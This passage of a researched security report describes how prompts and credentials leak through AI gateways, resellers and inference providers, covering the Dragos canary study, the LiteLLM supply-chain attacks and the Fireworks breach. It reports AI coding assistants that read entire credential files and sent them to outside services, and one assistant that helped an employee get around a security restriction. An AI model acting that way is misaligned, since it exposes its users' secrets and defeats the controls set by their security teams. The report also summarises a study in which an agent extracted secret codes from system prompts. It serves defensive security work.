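3. **The marketplace.** Some requests go to a marketplace where resellers compete to handle them, often on price. A reseller can read what it forwards, and the gateway may not know where the text goes next. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, a guide to one small gateway, concedes that operators report their own providers and that the gateway cannot check.
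4. **The inference provider.** This company runs the model on its own machines. The model needs the actual text, so the provider's staff, or an intruder on its servers, could read the contract. Some providers forward requests to yet another company.
5. **The logs.** Copies may remain in temporary caches and in records kept for debugging or for detecting abuse, as Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* explains. Engineers and safety reviewers may have access to these, and so may a thief who arrives weeks later.

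Encryption usually protects the contract between these stops, but each company decrypts it on arrival.

An application that buys model access directly from a large AI laboratory avoids the gateway and the marketplace, but the laboratory may still keep a copy of its prompts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, which means it does not store their prompts or the model's replies after processing. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company must by law report.

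OpenRouter also has a zero-retention setting. When a customer turns it on, OpenRouter sends requests only to providers with a policy of storing nothing, according to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*. The customer then relies on each provider to follow its policy.

A developer may not know who runs the service that finally receives a prompt. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes a researcher who put a decoy inference provider online. Automated scanners found it, and it soon appeared in directories of free AI services under the names of popular models. A real coding agent then sent it a session, including the conversation history.

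### What a canary can prove

Each of Dragos's prompts contained a web address, a login and a key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Dragos put each secret in a single prompt to a single provider and nowhere else, so anyone who later used one, or their software, must have seen that prompt or a copy of it. The secrets could in theory have leaked from Dragos's own records, but that would probably have exposed secrets sent to every provider, not mainly those sent by particular routes.

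The alert does not show which company along the route leaked the prompt. To narrow this down, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Dragos also used error messages and image requests to work out which systems had handled a prompt. It mapped about 2,000 routes this way, and hundreds included a system it could not identify.

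The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of secret. Security software often opens links automatically to check them, so a visit to a secret address may not mean that a person read the prompt. A login to someone else's AWS account is much harder to explain innocently. The experiment gives only a minimum number of leaks, because a thief can copy a prompt without touching the canary in it.

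### What Dragos found

In the worst of at least three apparent compromises of hosting companies, thieves took about two hundred AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours, then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They looked through file storage and two services that hold passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and tried to add their own users so they could return. Under30CEO reports that none of the three companies knew of the problem until Dragos told them.

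Some of the stolen keys came from prompts that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Moore concluded that someone was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. Dragos's prompts were travelling alongside those of real customers, so the thieves almost certainly copied the customers' prompts too, though Dragos could not observe this directly.

The second finding was that several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without a break-in. Moore also concluded that some of these resellers had passed prompts to people who then used the test credentials.

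Between July and October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI company opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so these privacy settings gave no visible protection. One link turned up in a workplace chat in China, where several devices opened it. According to Techno-Science, the first visit came 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt.

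Moore told Reuters that the company was MiniMax. The Reuters report, carried by The Standard as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, adds that the visits usually came from Singapore two or three days after the request. They happened only when a request went to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. Atlas Cloud, an American provider, had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data out of China.

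### The providers' replies

OpenRouter removed three providers and notified customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's version of one model), some as a precaution. It found no evidence of a breach in its own systems.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter had not named them. Both articles report that these companies published disclosures. The table gives their explanations and MiniMax's.

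| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts | Some requests to three models in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and took application credentials | Requests to one DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | Some requests for MiniMax models, 28 May to 11 November |
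| MiniMax | Its security system stored links from prompts and opened some to check for threats | Requests that arrived through other providers |

These may not be the companies where Dragos found signs of compromise, since Novita describes a mistake rather than a break-in. Phala's dates fall in the same two weeks as the theft of the two hundred keys, but that could be a coincidence.

MiniMax's explanation fits the regular visits from Singapore, and Atlas Cloud considers it consistent with its own findings. But to open a link two days later, MiniMax had to store part of the prompt, which customers had asked it not to do. MiniMax said it had kept no full conversations, had deleted the links and had stopped the practice.

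MiniMax's statement did not mention the link in the workplace chat. An employee might have pasted it there while checking whether it was dangerous, but even then, a person would have seen part of a customer's prompt. The statement also did not address attempts to download private collections of code that Dragos had mentioned in its prompts. These attempts began after the visits to the links stopped on 22 October, and Dragos could not tell who made them.

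Novita's account shows how a privacy setting can fail even when no one breaks into a system. According to Moore, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". A customer could choose Novita for its privacy policy, and Novita could then pass the request to a company with a different policy.

### Why thieves want AI credentials

The thieves who took Dragos's keys tried to switch on models in Bedrock, the AWS service that runs language models from Amazon, Anthropic and others. Amazon bills the account's owner for every request, so a stolen key gives a thief free use of the models. In 2024, Sysdig, a cloud-security company, documented a similar attack on ten cloud-hosted models and named this type of attack LLMjacking. The term covers both using stolen access and reselling it.

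Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes a business built on stolen access to cloud accounts. The security company Permiso had investigated several thefts, but none of the victims had turned on the logging that records prompts, so nobody knew what the thieves were doing. Permiso then turned on logging in its own AWS account and deliberately leaked a key to it on GitHub. It later recorded more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, nearly all for sexual role-play and some involving child abuse. Permiso concluded that someone was charging subscribers for a chat service and running it on other people's accounts.

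Attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use started about 40 days later, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. AWS noticed the leaked key and notified Permiso on the first day, but did not restrict the key for more than five weeks. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice.

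In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr describes a more recent test in which decoy servers offered visitors files of canary AWS keys. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of keys and began trying them within ten seconds on the cheapest generative model Amazon sells. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels did the same with another canary key, also within ten seconds. AWS refused every request to a model because hrbrmstr had given the keys no permissions.

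The machines also searched the decoys for the files where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools store credentials, so whoever ran them was looking specifically for AI keys. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief might have been testing keys before selling them, or might have wanted to use the model or find out what else a key gave access to. The refused requests do not show which. A separate group checked the email and text-message limits on stolen keys, which suggests that it wanted them for spam.

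Replacing keys every night would not have kept out a thief this fast. Canary keys work well against such a thief because the alert arrives during the theft.

### How secrets get into prompts

Dragos planted the secrets in its experiment, but real secrets often get into prompts because a developer puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application sends with every request. A password there travels the whole path each time anyone uses the application. A user may also be able to get the model to reveal it.

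In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested whether 363 models available through OpenRouter would reveal a secret in their system prompts. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code in any form, including translations and riddles. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to get the code out through ordinary user messages. The test software hid the code from the agent and counted an attempt as successful only when a reply contained the exact code.

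The researchers got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%, and from four more released after they had finalized the list. In 170 of these 300 cases, the successful attempt used a language other than English, most often French. Of the other 67 models on the list, 50 had no result yet and the researchers had discarded 17, so the study does not show that any model can protect a secret.

The 82% is the share of models that revealed the code at least once, so it doesn't measure how often a model would reveal it. The system prompt called the code only a "secret code", and the share might have been higher or lower if the code had been labelled as a database password. The researchers advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts.

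Coding agents can put secrets in prompts without anyone intending it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays two cases that NordLayer observed through a tool it sells for monitoring AI use. In the first, an engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review some proposed changes. The project's instructions were to get an access token from a configuration file, which also held production passwords and credentials for the company's personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant instead read all the settings stored on the computer, which exposed more passwords.

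The assistant itself eventually pointed out the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. NordLayer does not claim that anyone misused them, but by then they had reached every company that handled the prompts. The engineer needed only one token, so keeping it in a separate file would have prevented most of the exposure.

In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an AI assistant to read internal Confluence pages, but the company's approved connection seemed to block access. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The token got around the security team's restriction, which covered only the official connection.

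### Keeping secrets off the path

Some gateways and providers can remove credentials from a prompt before passing it on. This works for AWS keys, which have a recognisable format, but not for Ruth's contract, which has no such format. The filter also has to run before the text reaches any company that might leak it, so the safest place for it is inside the user's own organisation.

Moore recommends limiting how many companies receive text that a filter cannot recognise. An organisation can avoid sending the text to anyone by running a model on its own machines, though he concedes that this is expensive. Otherwise, he suggests buying directly from a major provider, or choosing which providers a gateway uses instead of accepting its default selection, which may favour the cheapest. Neither option removes the risk of a break-in at a provider that still receives the text.

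Customers can repeat Dragos's test on a small scale by putting canaries in their own prompts, with and without a privacy setting, and seeing whether anyone uses them. OpenRouter has adopted the same method to check where its providers send requests. The endpoints that lost their zero-retention label must pass validation to regain it.

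## LiteLLM and Mercor: a compromised AI gateway and a training-data supplier

In March and October 2026, attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, containing malware that copied credentials from the computers where people installed them. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories, confirmed that the March attack had affected it. In October, the attacker gained access with a key that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally exposed in May and failed to revoke.

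### Why a gateway holds so many keys

An organisation that uses models from several providers needs an API key from each. Copying those keys into every application makes it hard to tell which application ran up a bill, and replacing a key means changing every copy. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an administrator store the providers' keys in one place and give each application its own key, which works only at the gateway. LiteLLM checks that key, forwards the request using the provider's key and records the cost. It supports about 140 providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*.

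But an intruder who takes over the gateway gets every provider's key at once. According to Check Point, a security company quoted by TechRadar, these keys "provide direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required".

Check Point found two flaws in LiteLLM that made this possible. One let any user, even one with read-only access, reach the administrator's functions and take control of the gateway. The other let a user make LiteLLM send a request containing the provider's key to a server the user chose. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* calls both flaws critical, but TechRadar reports scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10, which are high and medium severity. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9.

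A gateway can also leak API keys without an attacker. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug in how it logged the results of guardrails, the checks that a customer adds to requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could write the request's API keys to logs that administrators and some other staff could read.

LiteLLM is also a code library that programmers build into their own software. ITPro reports 97 million downloads a month. Other packages, including tools for building agents, install it automatically, so a company may have LiteLLM on its machines without choosing it. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) warns that the March attack could therefore reach far more people than had installed LiteLLM on purpose.

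### March: the tampered security scanner

The March attack started with Trivy, an Aqua Security program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically each time they build a new version. A scanner that runs during a build may be able to read the build's credentials, including those for publishing the finished software.

On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used a Trivy automation account to publish a tampered version of the scanner, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also changed 75 of the 76 tags on the tool that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions. A tag labels a particular version, but a project's developers can move it to a different version. The attackers pointed the tags to the malicious release, so a project that requested an older version by its tag got the malware, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security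 Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

LiteLLM's build automatically installed the tampered Trivy. Five days later, an attacker uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the uploads bypassed the project's normal release process and were probably made through a maintainer's PyPI account.

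LiteLLM said it believed Trivy was the origin, but its investigation was still open at the time. Other evidence supports the link. Researchers connected LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack, and Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* found that the malware in LiteLLM used the same methods as another TeamPCP operation and contacted one of the same servers.

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, says PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). In 1.82.7, the malware ran only when a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that contained it. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing it was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used LiteLLM (Willison, 2026).

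The startup file also contained a mistake that exposed the attack. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the startup file again and started another copy, until the computer ran out of memory. According to Snyk, a developer named McMahon traced such a crash to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the mistake, the two versions might have stayed available for much longer.

The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, and passwords and API keys stored in a computer's settings. It encrypted what it found and sent it to servers the attackers controlled, one of which had a domain name resembling LiteLLM's.

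The March malware did not affect customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, because LiteLLM built the image from fixed versions of its packages. An organisation would often run a shared gateway this way, so the malware probably reached more developers' computers and build systems than central stores of provider keys.

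### How many organisations the March attack reached

In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) uses the first figure in its headline but also reports CloudSEK's caution that the numbers are a reconstruction of exposure and need independent verification. An exposed organisation is one whose credentials the malware could have taken, whether or not an intruder later entered its systems.

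Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that another security company, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The archive is good evidence that the malware took a lot of data, but weaker evidence of whose data it took. A company's domain might appear because the malware ran on one of its computers, because a contractor had a login there, or because a customer's settings file contained the address of one of its services, as many such files would for AWS.

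The two companies' totals are very close, but this does not make either total more reliable if both come from the same archive. To count victims, someone would have to ask the organisations whether the credentials were theirs, whether they still worked at the time and whether anyone used them.

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor is the best-known company to say the March attack affected it. It recruits contractors, many of them professionals such as doctors and lawyers, to write and grade material that AI laboratories use to train models. Mercor confirmed a security incident connected to LiteLLM, described itself as one of thousands of companies affected, and said outside specialists were helping it investigate.

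Lapsus$, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it, claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor. In its first statement, Mercor did not confirm that amount or say what the files contained. An extortion group has a reason to exaggerate, because a larger theft puts more pressure on the victim to pay. The claim is therefore much weaker evidence than Mercor's admission, which was against the company's interests.

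It is less clear how the LiteLLM attack gave anyone access to Mercor's files. The malware collected cloud credentials, so someone may have used credentials copied from a Mercor computer to open the company's storage. Security companies attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, not Lapsus$, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says that TeamPCP "reportedly collaborates" with Lapsus$. That would explain how Lapsus$ got the credentials, but TeamPCP could also have sold them to Lapsus$.

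Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the incident had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was unaffected. Pausing keeps a laboratory from adding more files to storage it no longer trusts, but does not undo the exposure of files that someone has already copied.

Contractors sued Mercor, alleging that it had failed to protect their personal information. Their complaints do not establish which records the thieves took. A company that hires people remotely may hold identity documents, bank details and recorded interviews. These are harder to replace than a password, and a person whose interview leaks cannot replace the face it shows.

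### What training files could reveal

For an AI laboratory, the most valuable files at a company like Mercor may be the ones that describe training tasks. Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at reviewing leases. A lawyer writes a task, such as finding every clause that could cost the tenant money unexpectedly, and a rubric, which lists what a good answer must include. During training, the model attempts the task many times, and a grader, often another model, scores each attempt against the rubric. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

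A competitor with the tasks and rubrics could train its own model on them without paying the lawyers. Even if it never used the files for training, it could learn which skills the laboratory was paying for and what the laboratory considered a good answer. If the files included private test questions, a developer who trained on those questions could raise its model's score without making the model much better at the work.

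The stolen files would be of limited use to a competitor. It would still need the computing power and methods to train a model, and tasks chosen to fix one model's weaknesses may do little for another. The files also lose value as models improve, because models learn nothing from tasks they can already do. An established company would also risk a lawsuit by using the files.

An attacker who could change the files as well as copy them might also poison the models trained on them. But read access does not always include write access, and a claim to have taken four terabytes is not evidence that the attacker changed any files.

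Nobody has shown that a competitor trained a model on Mercor's files or that anyone altered them. A competitor's use of the files would be hard to detect, because a model trained on a rubric does not normally reproduce it. A laboratory could make such use easier to detect by adding a few tasks about invented facts to its data, much as Dragos put fake credentials in prompts. If a competitor's model later reproduced those facts, the laboratory would have good evidence that someone had used its data.

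### October: from an exposed key to a malicious release

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes how LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Releases went through a private repository and used trusted publishing, the system of short-lived credentials that Cline had only partly put in place. LiteLLM signed its Docker images, and only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish.

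These safeguards did not cover an experimental tool that LiteLLM used to run its own AI agents. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file containing the tool's master key to a public repository. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key, which still worked for anyone who had copied it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the project's root-cause report (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the October attack to that key.

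The attacker used the master key on 10 October, four and a half months after the exposure, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which quotes the root-cause report. The agents on this tool proposed changes to LiteLLM's code, so the tool needed a GitHub credential. It held a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and anyone with that token could control all of the organisation's repositories. LiteLLM could instead have created a separate account with permission only to propose changes.

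The attacker took the owner's token and added code to LiteLLM's automated workflows. The code sent out the secrets those workflows could access, including tokens for two more engineers. The tool's own key was enough to get the credential, so no one had to trick an agent with planted instructions.

The rule about the office laptop might still have prevented a release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day. The new rule allowed one engineer to start a release and another to approve it. The attacker had tokens for both engineers' accounts, and on 21 October used one to start the release of version 1.107.0 and the other to approve it. Even under the old rule, the attacker might have found a way to change the settings with an owner's token, which IT-Administrator reports they used to turn off other protections on the code.

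LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malware. The altered workflow took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. A valid signature shows that software came from the developer's release process, but this time the attacker controlled that process. The altered version of Cline had lacked a signed record of its origin, but a user who checked the October LiteLLM release only for a valid signature would have found one. The build records named the wrong repository, though a person could easily miss the extra hyphen.

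Early reports in Help Net Security and IT-Administrator gave a different explanation for the theft. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that someone had entered an internal gateway through a recently patched flaw and found the engineers' tokens in its logs, where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had sometimes caused them to appear. LiteLLM later said that some of its early beliefs had been wrong or incomplete and that the root-cause report replaced them.

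### What the October malware took

The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Docker images containing it, including the one labelled "latest", were available from 11:46 to 14:20. This put users of the official image at risk, although the March compromise had not affected them. LiteLLM says customers who used its private registry were not at risk.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads of the version from PyPI. That number is plausible because the security company Socket estimates that LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 240,000 on average over the time the version was available. Most of those would have been of other versions, since many projects specify a fixed one. As with Cline, the number of downloads is not the number of users, though Martin writes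 of tens of thousands of users. The count also leaves out anyone who got the malware through a Docker image.

Like version 1.82.8 in March, the October release ran its malware whenever Python started. It also looked for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the database where a LiteLLM gateway stores its providers' keys. If that worked, one infected gateway would give the attacker access to every AI account its owner had connected.

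Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz considered this typical of LLMjacking. The testing is the strongest evidence that the October malware succeeded, because it shows someone trying to use credentials, not just software designed to collect them. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, when Martin's article appeared, and nobody has published how many of the credentials worked.

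An organisation that heard about the attack when PyPI withdrew the version had less than three hours to replace its AWS credentials before that testing began. It also had to remove the malware first, or the malware could steal the new credentials too. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM advised against starting with pip, Python's package installer, because pip runs on Python and would start the malware again. LiteLLM recommended deleting the malicious files directly, stopping the malware's background process and preferably rebuilding the whole environment before replacing any keys.

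### Revoking a key and limiting what it opens

Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack at its first step. LiteLLM listed the right key but didn't make sure that anyone revoked it. As at Cline, testing the old credential would have revealed the mistake. After the attack, LiteLLM said it was revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services, which should also disable any other keys it had forgotten.

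But revocation depends on someone noticing the leak, so LiteLLM also needed to limit what a stolen key could do. If the agent tool had held a credential that could only propose changes, the attacker would still have had to get a malicious change past a reviewer. If the tool had been reachable only from the company's network, the master key would have been useless to most outsiders.

In November LiteLLM switched to signing releases without a stored key. This leaves one less key to steal, but the change alone would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker had LiteLLM's own system sign it.

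Organisations that use a gateway could go back to giving each application its own provider keys, so that the keys are no longer concentrated in one place. That would limit the damage from one break-in, but it would also leave copies of the keys in more places, and someone would have to find and replace them all after an attack. A large organisation may do better to run a separate gateway for each department, using keys with low spending limits at the provider. An attacker who broke into one gateway would then get only that department's keys, and could spend only up to their limits.

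## Fireworks AI: one provider's breach and three customers' data

Fireworks AI is an inference provider for open AI models. In October 2026 an attacker misused its internal credentials, and by mid-November three of its customers had reported data thefts. Uber lost copies of drivers' licences, and Notion, which makes workplace software, lost conversations with its AI assistant. Cursor, the code editor, lost records of coding sessions. Credentials in those records helped the attacker get malware to as many as 5,000 of Cursor's users.

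Most of what is known about the breach comes from the four companies' own statements, which *Fireworks AI Breach* (Marc David, 2026) compares. The malware is better documented because outside researchers could examine it.

### Two events in October

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. They can send prompts to models on its machines or give it data to train and test their own models. These jobs may need to reach a customer's other systems, so customers store API keys and access tokens with Fireworks as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs.

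On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. In a bulletin three days later, it said this had affected a limited number of accounts. It had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or prompts.

The second event began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an attacker used that incident to enter Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the attacker took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day. It has found no further successful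 access to its customer platform since 25 October, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

On 9 November Fireworks published a longer list of what the attacker had reached. The list now included account and billing information, such as addresses, payment history and balances, but not card numbers. For a limited set of accounts, it also included secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A model normally needs all of them to run, so an incomplete set is probably worth less to a thief than part of a dataset.

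The second event does not seem to explain all of the difference. The passage TechRadar quotes presents the billing data, datasets and weights as discoveries made since the first bulletin, and the update describes the harm from 24 October as additional. Fireworks was only three days into its investigation when it reported a lack of evidence in that first bulletin, so the report should not have reassured customers much.

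Northflank, another platform breached that month, was more cautious and told customers to assume that every environment variable had leaked and to replace all their credentials, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). This creates work for customers who lost nothing, but it protects customers even if the investigation is incomplete.

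Infobae also reports that Wiz traced two companies' keys stolen from one of the affected platforms, which Infobae does not name. Wiz found that someone tested the keys about 30 minutes after the theft. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. A customer who is warned a day or two late can therefore still avoid most of the cost by replacing the key at once.

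| Date in 2026 | Event | Company reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials | Fireworks |
| 7 October | An attacker uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data | Uber |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin; Uber learns of the breach and cuts its data connections | Fireworks, Uber |
| 24 October | An attacker enters Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider | Fireworks |
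| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension | Cursor |
| 1 November | Cursor detects the attacker's last activity | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers reached a small set of data | Notion |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms that the data includes Notion AI transcripts | Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its update; Notion contacts affected customers | Fireworks, Notion |
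| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general | Uber |
| 13 November | Cursor traces the tampered extension to a key held by Fireworks | Cursor |

### Uber: valid credentials and silent alerts

The attacker took images of driver's licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes Uber's Iowa filing, which says the data was in cloud storage set up "specifically to enable the service provider's work". The stolen credentials did not open any of Uber's other systems.

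According to the filing, Uber's own cloud security team oversaw the storage, although some reports describe the data as stored at Fireworks. Uber could therefore decide which records to store, how long to keep them and what would set off an alert. Customers could learn little about their losses from Fireworks' first bulletin, because even if the attacker had touched no dataset on Fireworks' machines, a key stored there might open one somewhere else.

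Uber had alerts switched on, but none went off. The attacker used valid credentials and, in the filing's words, "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system". Alerts for unknown accounts or failed logins cannot catch this, because the activity is a supplier's account reading files it is allowed to read.

An alert on the amount of data read might have worked better. A request for tens of thousands of licences would stand out if Fireworks normally read a few hundred an hour, but not if it regularly read the whole collection. Marc David recommends making a supplier's key work only from the supplier's network, so that a thief can't use a copy of it elsewhere. That would have helped less here if the attacker was working from inside Fireworks' systems, as the filing's wording suggests.

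Storing less data would have limited the loss, whichever route the attacker took. The storage may have held both images and text because Fireworks' job was to read the text from the images. If so, Uber could have removed each licence once Fireworks had read it.

The attacker read Uber's data a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and started to contain it. Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October, and told Uber on 9 October. Uber cut the connection immediately, so a warning on 6 October might have prevented the theft. Fireworks may not have known by then which customers' storage the credentials could open, but it could have warned every customer that had given it access to storage.

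The reported number of victims rose as states published Uber's filings, which does not mean that the theft continued. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* gave figures for three states, totaling 7,870. ITPro later counted at least 16,236. Uber then put the total number of people notified at 149,346 in its Oregon filing, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, which cites TechCrunch.

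Uber determined on 13 October that the attacker had accessed personal information, but filed its notices four weeks later. Da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* that Uber had found no confirmed misuse of the data and is paying for credit monitoring. The monitoring may alert drivers to fraudulent loans in their names, but it cannot undo the exposure of their licence details.

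### Notion: conversations that Fireworks had agreed not to keep

For Notion, Fireworks ran open models that answered some users' requests. It also sorted conversations by subject for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use Notion AI. The stolen transcripts came from Insights and contained users' messages and the assistant's replies.

Fireworks first told Notion that the attackers had reached only synthetic test data. Even so, Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day, 3 November, and deleted all its data there. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and it confirmed this on 8 November. Disconnecting quickly protected any later conversations, but deleting the transcripts could not recover the copies the attackers already had.

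The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where a team or company keeps its work. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports about 1% of users instead, but a workspace may have two members or several thousand, so the share of users could be much higher or lower.

For the great majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts did not identify the writer or the workspace. They also left out the results of the assistant's tools, so the contents of a document it had opened would not appear unless the assistant's reply repeated them. But the text of a conversation can still identify people. If Ruth had asked Notion AI to draft a letter refusing Amir a discount, the transcript might well contain both their names and the price.

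Some users had also pasted credentials into their messages. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that on 11 November Notion revoked keys to its own service that it had found in affected users' messages. If the attackers took the transcripts on 24 October, they had eighteen days to try those keys. Notion could not revoke passwords for other companies' services, so it told users to replace any they had typed. Owners of affected workspaces can send members a link to download their own transcripts, so members don't have to remember what they pasted.

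Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from retaining its data, but does not explain in its notice why the transcripts were there. Fireworks says it found no impact on its inference services, which keep no data by default.

Both statements could be true. A company might upload a file to have a large number of old conversations sorted, and a promise about live prompts might not cover a copy on another machine. UA.News, again relaying TechCrunch, connects the theft to Fireworks' development system. If real transcripts were on a machine meant for testing, that would also explain why Fireworks mistook them for test data. Neither company has confirmed this, but a customer that relies on zero data retention should ask whether it also covers uploaded files and the supplier's development machines.

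### Cursor: from a stored key to a false update

A coding agent's session can leave a record called a trace, which may include the user's requests, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their output. AI developers value traces as training data because they show how an agent handled real work. Cursor could use traces for training from users who had not turned on the Privacy Mode setting, and it shared some of them with Fireworks.

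Traces can easily capture credentials when an agent opens a settings file, as in the case NordLayer observed. The copy in the trace remains after the developer deletes the file, and any key in it works until someone revokes it.

Cursor published its account of the attack on 13 November. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describe the following steps.

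1. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area that the two companies used for sharing data. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks.
2. The key allowed its holder to read files but not change them. The attacker copied traces, mostly from 2025, and some contained API credentials that Cursor had not removed.
3. With these credentials the attacker entered online services that Cursor used for its own business. They held archived source code, customers' contact details, some support emails, summaries of conversations with agents, and credentials that customers had once sent to the support team.
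4. The attacker also obtained an internal credential that could publish extensions. Cursor noticed unusual activity, revoked Fireworks' key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attacker already had this one.
5. On 29 October the attacker used it to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. Users' editors received them as a normal update.

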